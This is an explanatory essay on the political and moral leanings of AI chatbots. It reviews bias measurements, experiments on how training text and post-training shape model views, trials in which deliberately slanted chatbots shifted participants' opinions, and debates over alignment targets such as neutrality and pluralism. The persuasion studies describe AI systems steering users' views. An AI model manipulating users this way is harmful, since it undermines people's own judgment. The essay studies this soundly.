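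In response to Schaul's test, Anthropic said it tests extensively for bias before every launch, and OpenAI said it works to measure and reduce political bias. The statements he quotes include no newer scores.

### How often contested questions come up

OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies show any sign of political bias. Most of that traffic has nothing to do with politics, so the figure doesn't show how often bias appears in political conversations. *IssueBench* gives a rough idea of how common those conversations are. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues identified 32,100 political messages among 1.77 million opening messages to chatbots, or about 2%. If ChatGPT had the same share, up to one in 200 of its replies to political messages would show signs of bias. The true share of political messages is uncertain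 because the researchers used only English messages and filtered out many others before searching.

Even one in 200 is far below the 80% rate of one-sided answers that Schaul found. Everyday political questions may be milder than his, and ChatGPT may write more balanced answers when it has more space. OpenAI's grader may also overlook slants that a reporter would notice. Researchers could separate these explanations by having people rate a sample of real political conversations, with the users' consent.

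About a quarter of the political messages in *IssueBench* asked for help with writing, so tests based on essays and speeches cover a common kind of request but not most requests. These tests also leave out the rest of the conversation. Bruinsma points out that a regular user's earlier messages can influence a reply, and his team tested only single prompts. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, a single sentence about the user's politics changed many answers.

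Contested moral questions may be rare in real conversations. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of the values Claude expressed in real conversations, found mostly practical and epistemic values, such as being useful and accurate. A model with progressive views and one with mainstream views could express these values equally often. They would differ only in the small share of conversations that turn to questions such as abortion or the death penalty.

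## Experiments on what shapes a model's views and whether they move users

Grok and Claude answered The Economist's question about gender identity in schools differently, but the comparison can't show why. Their developers used different text, raters and written instructions, and any of these could explain the difference. Testing more models doesn't help, because models that differ in one of these ways usually differ in several.

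A controlled comparison changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. For example, researchers can train two models of identical design on different text, or question the same model before and after post-training. The same reasoning applies to users. If people who talk to a left-leaning chatbot hold left-leaning views, the chatbot may have persuaded them, or they may have chosen it because they already agreed with it. Assigning people to chatbots at random rules out the second explanation.

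### A model trained on text from before 1931

One way to test how training text influences a model's views is to train it only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a model called Talkie on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The Economist put survey questions to it. According to Why Evolution Is True, Talkie's answers rated God as extremely important, expressed great pride in British citizenship, and favoured law and order more strongly than those of any current model in the test.

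These answers are more traditional than current models' answers, but they concern religion, nation and order, so they are weak evidence of Talkie's views on abortion or assisted dying. The current models are also a poor comparison because their post-training differed from Talkie's. To teach Talkie to hold a conversation, Levine and colleagues first used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, encyclopedias and other reference works of the period. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score its replies, and finished with conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

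These steps could have changed Talkie's values in opposite directions. Training on etiquette manuals teaches the manners of their time along with the form of a reply, while Claude's scores may favor modern attitudes, even though they were meant to measure how well Talkie followed instructions. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's feedback made Talkie behave in ways that don't fit its period. Some later text also got past their filter, and Talkie has a little knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations.

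Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on text from the web, with the same design and amount of computation. They compared the two on knowledge, language and arithmetic, but not on moral views. Anyone can download the twin from talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, but only as a base model. For a better comparison, researchers could put moral questions to both base models, or give the twin the same post-training as Talkie and compare the two assistants.

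Even a clear difference between the twins would not show what the public thought in 1930, because the people who wrote books, patents and court decisions were a much narrower group, just as people who are always online are today.

### State media in the training text

Talkie's developers replaced all of the training text at once. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies, including an experiment with a much smaller change. They continued training Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, then compared its answers with the original model's. With as few as 6,400 added documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government of the two answers nearly 80% of the time when questions were in Chinese, compared with about 50% expected if the added text had no effect.

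In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their summary for Good Authority, the researchers describe asking both models in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it is, and the retrained model answered that China is a democracy. The researchers caution that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. The same documents scattered through the original training text would probably have had a smaller effect.

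Commercial models probably learn from such text too. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public training collection matched state-coordinated media, about 41 times as many as matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. When they gave commercial models the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models completed it correctly 3–10% of the time. Nine people compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of cases.

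The last study covered 37 countries, each with its own dominant language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English. The original tests used models that companies have since retired, but the researchers repeated this study with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and found the same pattern.

This pattern is only a correlation. Local-language answers may be unusually favourable, but English answers may also be unusually critical, because outsiders write much of the English text about a country such as Turkmenistan. The Llama 2 experiment makes the researchers' explanation more credible because they changed the text themselves.

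None of these questions was about abortion or the death penalty, but the experiment still matters for moral views because a modest amount of one-sided text changed the answers on the subject it covered. A parallel test could train one copy of a model further on essays by progressives and another on an equal amount of text by conservatives, then ask both the same moral questions. Feng and colleagues had already done something similar with partisan text in 2023.

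### The same model before and after post-training

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. They tested 11 models, now all obsolete, on 89 political statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. Each statement appeared in its original form, reworded, and reversed to express the opposite political side. They asked about each form in ten ways and ran every prompt three times, which produced 88,110 responses. The models answered nearly all the prompts in their own words, and a program classified each reply as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

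For the statements of each side, the researchers subtracted the share of replies that disagreed from the share that agreed. The overall score is

(*R* − *L*) / 2

where *R* is the result for right-wing statements and *L* the result for left-wing ones. It runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, so *L* is 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, *R* is −0.3. Its score is (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4.

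A model that agreed with everything would score (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, so a tendency to agree, which may have distorted the moral foundations results, can't produce a political lean here.

The base models all scored around zero. Their post-trained versions were clearly further left in all three families of open models (Falcon, Llama and Mistral), and no model was clearly on the right. The lean was about the same on cultural and economic statements. Of OpenAI's two post-trained models, GPT-3.5 leaned well to the left, but GPT-4 was close to the centre.

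A base model can score near zero because its answers vary almost at random, so such a score doesn't establish that base models are neutral and that post-training gives them opinions. The Llama 7B base model looked moderately left-wing with one way of asking and strongly right-wing with another. Faulborn and colleagues acknowledge that base models are not trained to answer such prompts and that only a limited number of the models' replies were usable.

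Post-training both teaches a model to answer questions and changes its answers, and comparing scores before and after post-training can't separate the two effects. Suppose a base model answers meaningfully in 20% of its usable replies, with an average score of −0.4, and answers at random in the rest, with an average score of 0. Its overall score is 0.2 × −0.4 = −0.08, which looks neutral. If post-training only taught the model to answer meaningfully every time, its score would fall to −0.4, although none of its opinions had changed.

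Santurkar and colleagues' comparison has a similar limitation. A better design would post-train several copies of one base model equally thoroughly, varying only the raters or the written principles. All the copies could then answer questions, so any political difference between them would come from the raters or principles.

The choice of statements also affects the size of the lean. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support, and with a World Values Survey statement that the government should make sure everyone is provided for. Many people hold both views. Overall, the Political Compass Test made GPT-3.5 look further left than the World Values Survey did. The Political Compass score also has no human baseline, so it can show that post-training moved a model to the left, but not whether that moved it towards or away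 from the public's views.

### Differences between developers and languages

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) inferred models' views from their descriptions of people rather than from opinion questions. In late 2024, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positively its own description portrayed the person. The researchers had labelled each person with causes that person supported or opposed, such as equality or free markets, and calculated each model's average rating for each label. A model that describes supporters of equality more warmly than other models do is therefore relatively favourable to equality.

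The ratings varied most along a scale from what the researchers call progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish were on the progressive side, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were on the conservative side. Models from Western companies also gave relatively favourable ratings to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights.

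The effects of language and developer are hard to separate because many models support only a few languages. The researchers asked YandexGPT, a Russian model, questions only in Russian and English, but asked Claude in all six languages. If every model gives more nationalist answers in Russian, a Russian company's model will look more nationalist on average, even if the company did nothing to cause it.

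Comparing American models in English removes this problem. Google's Gemini was more favourable than the others to people associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. These results are almost two years old and don't describe the companies' current models.

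The study's title goes further than its evidence. Buyl and colleagues didn't measure the politics of any company's owners or staff, and they say they did not aim to identify what caused the differences. Developers may have passed on their own views, but the results are also consistent with companies choosing different training text or catering to different customers. The researchers suggest that catering to different customers explains the contrast between two Chinese models. Baidu's was relatively favourable to centralised planning and appears to be aimed at the Chinese market, whereas Alibaba's was warmer towards people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups and seems more international.

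### Rival explanations for the left lean

If post-training does move models to the left, the raters' opinions are an obvious possible cause. OpenAI's early raters were mostly young and educated, which fits this explanation, but the public's preference for neutral answers counts against it. None of these studies varied only the raters.

The aims of post-training may also favour the left, regardless of who carries it out. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes this argument, linking the aims of alignment to psychological and ethical differences between left and right. More in Common similarly suggests that models learn to be inoffensive. If a model learns above all to avoid harm and treat groups equally, it may well oppose the death penalty and accept homosexuality. This would help explain why models from American, European and Chinese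 companies take similarly progressive stances on social tolerance.

The argument is less convincing for economic questions. It isn't obvious that higher taxes on the wealthy are less offensive than lower ones, yet Faulborn and colleagues found about the same lean on economic and cultural statements. GPT-4's position near the centre and Grok's move to the right in 2025 also count against calling the lean an "inevitability". The evidence better fits a weaker version of the argument, in which these aims push models to the left but companies can counteract that push.

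Company policy is a third possibility, and in some cases it clearly matters. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Such a rule can shape answers even if the training text and the raters are balanced. But the training text explains the findings of Waight and colleagues more easily than policy does, because American companies have no obvious reason to make their models more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

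Training text from sources such as Reddit could also contribute to the general left lean. The near-zero scores of base models seem to count against this, but as the worked example showed, a lean in the text could be hidden until a model learns to answer questions. Several of these causes probably operate together. There is fairly good evidence that training text and post-training can each change a model's answers, but much weaker evidence about which part of post-training is responsible.

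### Training a model on a simulated citizens' assembly

Developers can also try to choose whose views a model adopts. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues trained a small open model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a group of people who are selected to resemble the wider public and who discuss issues before reaching a decision. Here, language models played the citizens, with profiles based on US census data. The researchers measured the trained model's preferences between pairs of outcomes and reported that its political bias fell, including in choices it had not seen in training.

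The experiment shows that further training can bring a model's preferences closer to a chosen target, but no real citizens took part, so it can't show that the target matched the public's preferences. This is a serious gap because Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found that models play liberals more accurately than conservatives. A simulated assembly could be less conservative than a real one with the same members, or include caricatures of conservatives. The test also relied on choices between outcomes, so it is unclear whether the training would change the model's essays or advice.

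### Whether chatbots change people's opinions

Three teams have run randomized experiments to test whether talking to a model changes people's views. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, and Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave their models a slant. Aldahoul and colleagues instead chose existing models that had shown strong views on the topic in the team's own tests.

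| Experiment | People | Chatbot | Compared with | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | 299 | GPT-3.5 Turbo with a liberal or conservative slant | the same model without a slant | after the chat |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | 1,500 | existing models with strong views on the topic | no chatbot | after the chat |
| Lyu and colleagues, first study | 124 | GPT-4o with one of two moral outlooks | the other outlook | two weeks later |
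| Lyu and colleagues, second study | 274 | GPT-4o with one of two moral outlooks | no chatbot | after the chat |

Fisher and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and did not tell them that a chatbot might be biased. The participants first gave their opinions on two obscure topics, one that liberals typically support and one that conservatives do, such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end by divorce. They then exchanged three to 20 messages with the chatbot about each topic and gave their opinions again.

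On the conservative topics, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had about 2.7 times (*e*^0.98) the odds of a larger shift towards the conservative side as those who talked to the neutral model. The liberal model moved both parties in the liberal direction. The conservative model did not significantly move Republicans on these topics, perhaps because they already agreed with it. On the liberal topics, the conservative model moved both parties away from the liberal position, and the odds of a larger shift were more than four times as high as with the neutral model.

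The participants also divided a city budget among four areas, showed the chatbot their plan, discussed it and then submitted a final version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people who talked to a model from the opposing side.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
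| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Not all of these changes are clearly due to the slant. Compared with people who used the neutral model, the Democrats differed significantly on education and veterans, and the Republicans on education and public safety. Participants who recognised that their chatbot was biased were influenced about as much as those who did not.

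The neutral model influenced participants too, moving both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal side on the liberal topics, even though it had refused to take a position on 76% of the questions in the Political Compass Test. A model that avoids stating opinions can therefore still change people's views through the information it gives. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the neutral model's information was slanted or whether learning about an unfamiliar topic from any source would have had the same effect.

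The trial by Aldahoul and colleagues is closer to ordinary use. Each participant answered four policy questions, and the researchers randomized, for each question, whether the participant talked to a chatbot first. Those who did had to spend at least three minutes on the question, and the median was just under four. About two-thirds of their messages asked for information, and only 3.5% asked for the chatbot's position. The researchers then checked whether participants' answers matched those the model had given in a separate test, which the participants never saw.

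Talking to the chatbot made people five percentage points more likely to share its position, with a 95% margin of error of about three points. The effect was seven points on immigration and eight on policing. People who followed politics closely were no harder to influence than others, although a difference would have been hard to detect in a sample this size.

Participants without a chatbot spent a median of only 16 seconds on a question. Some of the effect may come from thinking about the question for longer, if that moved people towards the chatbot's position. A third group that read a balanced article for as long as the chatbot group spent talking would have shown how much the chatbot contributed. The trial measured opinions only once, straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

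Aldahoul and colleagues point out that a model can persuade people in a liberal direction on one issue and in a conservative direction on another. An experiment that measured only a general shift to the left could therefore find no effect for a model with a mixed profile, even if the model had changed many people's opinions on both issues.

Lyu and colleagues studied moral reasoning, which is more general than opinions on particular policies. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules, such as never intentionally killing an innocent person, and another to seek the best overall consequences. In their first study, participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again after another two weeks.

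In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces the better outcome, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other half, the harm isn't worth it on either view. The standard method for scoring such dilemmas is

*U* = *B* − *A*

*D* = *A* / (1 − *U*)

where *A* is the share of the conflicting dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, *B* is the same share for the others, *U* is concern for consequences and *D* is concern for rules. Someone who rejects the harm in six of the ten conflicting dilemmas and nine of the ten others has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86.

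Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in concern for rules and 0.98 in concern for consequences, both in the direction of their chatbots' outlooks. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.53 means the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 70% of the other group.

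Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas that participants had already discussed, so some may have remembered what they had decided about each one. New dilemmas would have better tested whether their general moral outlook had changed. A fifth of the original 160 participants also did not complete all three sessions.

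In the second study, after discussing the dilemmas, participants said whether they would support 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed with them. The researchers estimated that the rule-based chatbot reduced support for ten of the policies by increasing people's concern for rules, and that it reduced willingness to vote for all 11. They found no such effect for the chatbot that focused on consequences.

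These are indirect effects, meaning only the part of the change in support that a statistical model attributes to people's concern for rules. They don't establish how much talking to the chatbot changed support for each policy overall. The estimates also depend on the assumption that nothing else explains why people with a stronger concern for rules supported fewer of the policies, and random assignment to chatbots can't guarantee that.

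The estimated changes were politically mixed. Concern for rules reduced support for abortion rights, assisted dying and gun restrictions, but it also reduced support for government surveillance and harsher interrogation of terrorism suspects, and made people less willing to vote for the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry more about breaking moral rules are warier of endorsing any new policy. If they are right, a chatbot with a consistent moral outlook could make its users more conservative on abortion and more progressive on the death penalty without mentioning either issue.

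## What a mixed profile means for value alignment

A mixed profile is a failure of alignment only if the model should have answered differently, and people disagree about how a model should answer. The invented model compared earlier with Gallup's poll gave the most common American answer on six of eight behaviours, but sided with Democrats against the wider public on the death penalty and changing one's gender. If a model should match the public, it made two mistakes. If a model should take no side on divisive questions, it made six, because it also gave verdicts on gay relations, abortion, assisted suicide and animal testing. If a model should give the morally right answer, the poll can't show whether it made any mistakes.

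Those are three targets a developer could choose. Two others are to represent many views at once and to follow published principles.

### Matching the public

The main argument for matching a model's moral views to the public's is democratic legitimacy. A few companies decide how chatbots answer moral questions, and most users have no say. Under majority rule, a developer's opinion would count no more than anyone else's. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) agree with the philosopher Iason Gabriel that alignment is a political problem and that its principles should ideally be chosen through a democratic and fair process.

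Someone still has to choose which public the model should match, and majorities in Sweden and Egypt would want different answers on homosexuality. Majority opinion also changes, as it did in the United States on gay relations. If the moral question has one right answer, a model that matched the public both before and after that change would have been wrong at one of those times.

Supporters can reply that democracies correct their mistakes, and that developers can update a model after each new survey. Developers can also limit the majority with a list of rights, but somebody must choose the rights, and the model then follows principles as well as public opinion. Updating has a weakness too, because a model built to match last year's majority could help keep that majority in place if chatbots pull users towards the answers they give, as some experiments suggest. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues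 (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, ask how developers can avoid hard-coding today's mainstream norms in ways that hold back later moral change.

Even an agreed public doesn't settle which reply to give, because there are several ways to combine people's preferences. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of formulas for combining a jury's ratings of a reply. If *n* people give it the ratings *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, its overall score is

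*w* = [(*u*₁^(1 − *α*) + … + *u*ₙ^(1 − *α*)) / *n*]^(1 / (1 − *α*))

where *α* controls how much a low rating counts. When *α* is 0, the score is the ordinary average. When *α* is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean takes its place. As *α* grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest single rating. Suppose three people rate two replies about assisted dying out of 10:

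| Reply | Ratings | Average (*α* = 0) | Geometric mean (*α* = 1) | Lowest rating (*α* → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports assisted dying | 9, 9, 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Sets out both sides | 6, 6, 5 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5 |

The one-sided reply has the better average score and would win a majority vote. The balanced reply wins on the other two measures, which give more weight to the third person's strong objection. Choosing *α* is therefore also a moral decision because, as Sorensen and colleagues warn, majority rule risks a tyranny of the majority and averaging can give fanatics too much influence.

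### What people ask of AI

People may not want a chatbot to repeat their opinions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked them to tell an AI model how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. About 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Those who named a bias disagreed about its direction, with one complaining of a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and another of a "white male eurocentric" one.

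Truthfulness also meant different things to different people. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted facts even if they were unpopular. People also disagreed about guardrails, the limits on what an AI will say. Of the 11% who mentioned them, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. Averaging these preferences would produce a moderately strict model that might satisfy neither group.

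These answers weaken the argument that models should match opinion polls for the sake of democratic legitimacy. A person who opposes the death penalty may still prefer a model that leaves the question to them, and a developer who respected that wish would not train the model to share their opinion. The evidence is limited, however, because the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, with few from Africa, South America or Asia. Their answers averaged 40 words, so people may have left out things they take for granted. Two researchers who coded the same answers agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

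### Representing many views

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can be pluralistic, and each would produce a different reply to the question "Is it morally acceptable for a doctor to help a patient die?" When Pew asked Americans about this, 34% called it acceptable, 35% called it wrong and 29% said it was not a moral issue.

*Overton pluralism* means giving all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Asked about assisted dying, a model would explain why some people accept it, why others condemn it and why others don't see it as a moral matter. The reply can depend on what share of the population counts as significant. If the cut-off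 were 30%, the last view, with 29% support, would fall short.

*Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from whatever perspective the user requests. If someone asks for the Catholic Church's position on assisted suicide, the model should explain why the Church opposes it. Requests for a group's view are harder when its members disagree. In Pew's survey, 55% of liberal Democrats called assisted suicide acceptable, so a model that gave "acceptable" as the liberal view would misrepresent nearly half of them.

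*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. In 100 separate conversations, a model that did this would call assisted dying acceptable about 34 times, call it wrong 35 times and say it is not a moral issue 29 times. Each user would see only one of these answers and might not know that other users get different ones.

A mixed profile counts as a failure under some of these definitions but not others. Under Overton pluralism, a model should not give a single verdict on contested issues, so taking the majority's side is as much of a fault as taking the progressive side. Under steerable pluralism, the default answer hardly matters as long as the model can take a different view when asked. Under distributional pluralism, a model that always gives the majority's answer can do worse than one that sometimes gives the minority's, as in the earlier example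 of a 60/40 split.

Each definition has drawbacks. Overton pluralism can make a marginal position look as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Models had difficulty doing this in 2024, though GPT-5 has since estimated Americans' moral disagreements fairly well. Steerable pluralism requires someone to decide which perspectives to exclude, and it can reduce a group to a stereotype. Under distributional pluralism, a model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. By Gallup's figures, a model whose answers matched those of US adults would tell about seven users in 100 that extramarital affairs are morally acceptable.

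Current training may also make distributional pluralism harder to achieve. Sorensen and colleagues compared the answers of base and post-trained models with survey answers from the United States, Germany and Japan. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answer shares are identical. Post-training increased the distance from Americans' answers from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B. As with the earlier poll comparisons, this is better evidence that the models' answers became less varied than that their understanding got worse.

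The definitions suit different uses. A researcher who wants to simulate a survey needs a distributional model, while a daughter wondering how to respond to her father's request to die would probably learn more from an Overton-pluralistic one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary training may be compatible with the Overton form, since longer replies typically include several perspectives. An earlier method produced such replies by having one model summarise the outputs of several others, each adapted to a different community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to produce these replies directly.

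### Neutrality and the US order on "woke AI"

Neutrality is attractive for a product that people of every party use. A model that takes no side on abortion can help both supporters and opponents, and raters in the United States preferred neutral replies even over replies that matched their own party. OpenAI's test for political bias, described earlier, suits the goal of neutrality.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models built to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A neutral model must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's examples of DEI include "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's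 outputs unless a user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the guidance for carrying out the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Vought told agencies to update their purchasing rules by March 2026 and to collect basic documents from sellers, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests that use pairs of opposing political prompts. The guidance gives no method for deciding whether a judgment is ideological, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

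Agencies have since turned the principles into contract terms. The clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) bars models from systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". This goes further than the order's ban on intentional bias, because an unintended lean could also break the contract. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has drafted its own clause. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) reports that the draft again named DEI as a dogma. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, a revised version kept the "unbiased AI principles", and the agency took comments on it until August 2026.

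A mixed profile would offer little protection under the Energy Department's wording. A model that opposed both the death penalty and changing one's gender would favour neither party consistently, but it would favour a viewpoint on each issue. Agreeing with the majority wouldn't help either, since a majority opinion is still a viewpoint.

Neutrality requires a list of contested issues, and drawing up that list involves moral judgment. Animal testing qualifies if "contested" means that the public is closely divided, but hardly qualifies if it means that the parties are far apart, since Gallup found a party gap of only eight points. Polygamy meets neither definition in the United States, although some countries permit it. The order reflects such a judgment, since it treats ideas associated with the left as dogmas and names none from the right. EPIC, a US privacy group, and its coalition partners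 object that the draft contract terms leave neutrality undefined but let the government test models against its own benchmarks. They fear that an administration could use this power to press developers to serve its political aims.

Defenders of neutrality can accept that the list depends on moral judgment and still prefer a published list to case-by-case decisions. A developer could withhold verdicts on any question where each side has the support of at least 30% of adults. This rule would cover abortion and assisted suicide but not polygamy, though critics could dispute the threshold. Brookings similarly calls true neutrality unattainable but cites Stanford researchers on how a model can approximate it, by declining political questions, presenting all reasonable viewpoints or labeling an answer as non-neutral. The US order also tells the budget office to let sellers be transparent by publishing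 a model's instructions, specifications or test results. This leaves room for developers to aim for openly stated values instead of neutrality.

### Following written principles

Anthropic aligns Claude to a written constitution, whose principles the model uses to assess and revise its own replies. Anyone can read and criticise these principles, whereas raters' reasons for preferring one reply to another usually stay hidden. A model aligned this way would be wrong to oppose the death penalty only if the principles didn't support that position, whatever the public thinks. The principles could also require a mix of progressive and mainstream views.

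Broad principles often support more than one answer. Pourdavood quotes one that calls for the response "most supportive of life, liberty, and personal security", but in a dispute over assisted dying, life may support one side and liberty the other. Principles can also conflict with each other. Claude is supposed to choose the least discriminatory response, but also, under a principle that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote, the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience. These could require different answers in a country where most people condemn homosexuality. Claude rated homosexuality as always justifiable, so the principle against discrimination may have had more influence, but the published text isn't enough to confirm this.

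The principles may also be influenced by the culture of the people who write them. Anthropic tried to address this by having about 1,000 Americans help write a constitution on Polis, an online platform for group deliberation. Pourdavood reports that the resulting model showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the researchers' version. But all the participants were American, and in his own test, Claude's answers correlated more strongly with Germany's national averages (0.86) than with those of the United States (0.77), which ranked 14th. Public input on principles also doesn't settle how to apply them, since people who agree that a model should treat everyone fairly can still disagree about transgender athletes.

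A larger and more international group could write the next constitution. A little evidence suggests that models are less likely to distort text negotiated across cultures. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works, and it often changed the values they expressed. It turned an appeal by Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, for humane treatment of refugees into a case for immigration control, but it summarised United Nations documents more faithfully. But summarising a text is a different task from learning to follow it, and GPT-3 is obsolete. Publishing how the principles rank when they conflict would do more to help outsiders check whether a model follows them.

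### Aiming at what is right

One possible objection to all four targets is that a model should simply give the right answer. Some people condemned slavery while most of their neighbours accepted it, and others defended it after most had turned against it. Both groups departed from the mainstream of their time, but nearly everyone today thinks only the first was right. A model's departure from public opinion can likewise be an error or an improvement. We can't use polls to determine which, because they record what people believe. Johnson and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that patterns in people's stated moral beliefs are not a moral foundation for conclusions about what is right.

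When a model agrees with the majority on assisted dying but disagrees on the death penalty, neither result shows whether its view is right. A researcher who calls the model's progressive answers "bias" has assumed that the public is right, and one who calls them "progress" has assumed that it is wrong.

The strongest objection to this target is that people have no agreed way to check moral answers, so in practice the developer's own convictions would decide. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale already accuse AI companies of "private, unaccountable sovereignty" because the companies define truth and proper behaviour for a worldwide audience. A company that believed its model had found the moral truth might see even less reason to consult anyone.

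A model's moral reasoning can be partly checked. Suppose a model opposes the death penalty because courts sometimes convict innocent people. Evidence can show how often this happens, and an evaluator can ask the model about a murderer whose guilt is certain. If the model still opposes execution, its stated reason wasn't the whole explanation. Such checks can expose false premises and weak reasoning, but two well-informed and consistent positions may both pass them. Johnson and colleagues favour a moral pluralism that allows for this. It accepts several legitimate values that can conflict, but doesn't treat them all as equal, because some may be more coherent or better suited to a situation. A model built on that idea could argue for a conclusion while admitting that informed people reject it.

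### Millions of users and a few models

A chatbot with a mixed profile can give the same answer to millions of people, while a newspaper columnist with one is a single voice among many. Suppose a million Americans ask about medical aid in dying and the model supports it in 98.9% of conversations, the average for five models in *MillStone*. About 11,000 of them would get a different reply. If each had instead asked a randomly chosen adult whether doctor-assisted suicide is morally acceptable, about 450,000 would have heard that it is wrong, according to Gallup's figures. The two questions differ slightly, but people would hear much less variety from the model.

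Sorensen and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that outcomes become less fair when many decision makers rely on the same system. If every employer used one program to screen applicants, anyone it wrongly rejected would have nowhere else to apply. Moral advice is less binding, since users can ignore it or ask a friend. But when a widely used model is wrong about a moral question, it gives the wrong answer to everyone who asks. Aiming at what is right is therefore riskier for a popular chatbot than for a single adviser, which strengthens the case for showing people several views.

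Competition between companies helps only if their models differ, and the five in *MillStone* were almost unanimous on 26 issues. Brookings also warns against building rival chatbots for each political camp, because they would divide people further. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that companies consider adapting models to users' different values. In their data, 12% of people wanted some form of customisation and 1% opposed it. Adapting a model to each user would restore variety across the population, but each person might hear less disagreement. Users could avoid this if they thought to ask the model for the best opposing case.

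### From "mixed" to "balanced"

A model with a mix of progressive and mainstream views can still be one-sided in every conversation, because the mix describes its answers to many questions and a user may ask only one. In The Washington Post's test, Grok argued only for the right on transgender rights and only for the left on several other topics, so someone who asked about any one of these heard a single side.

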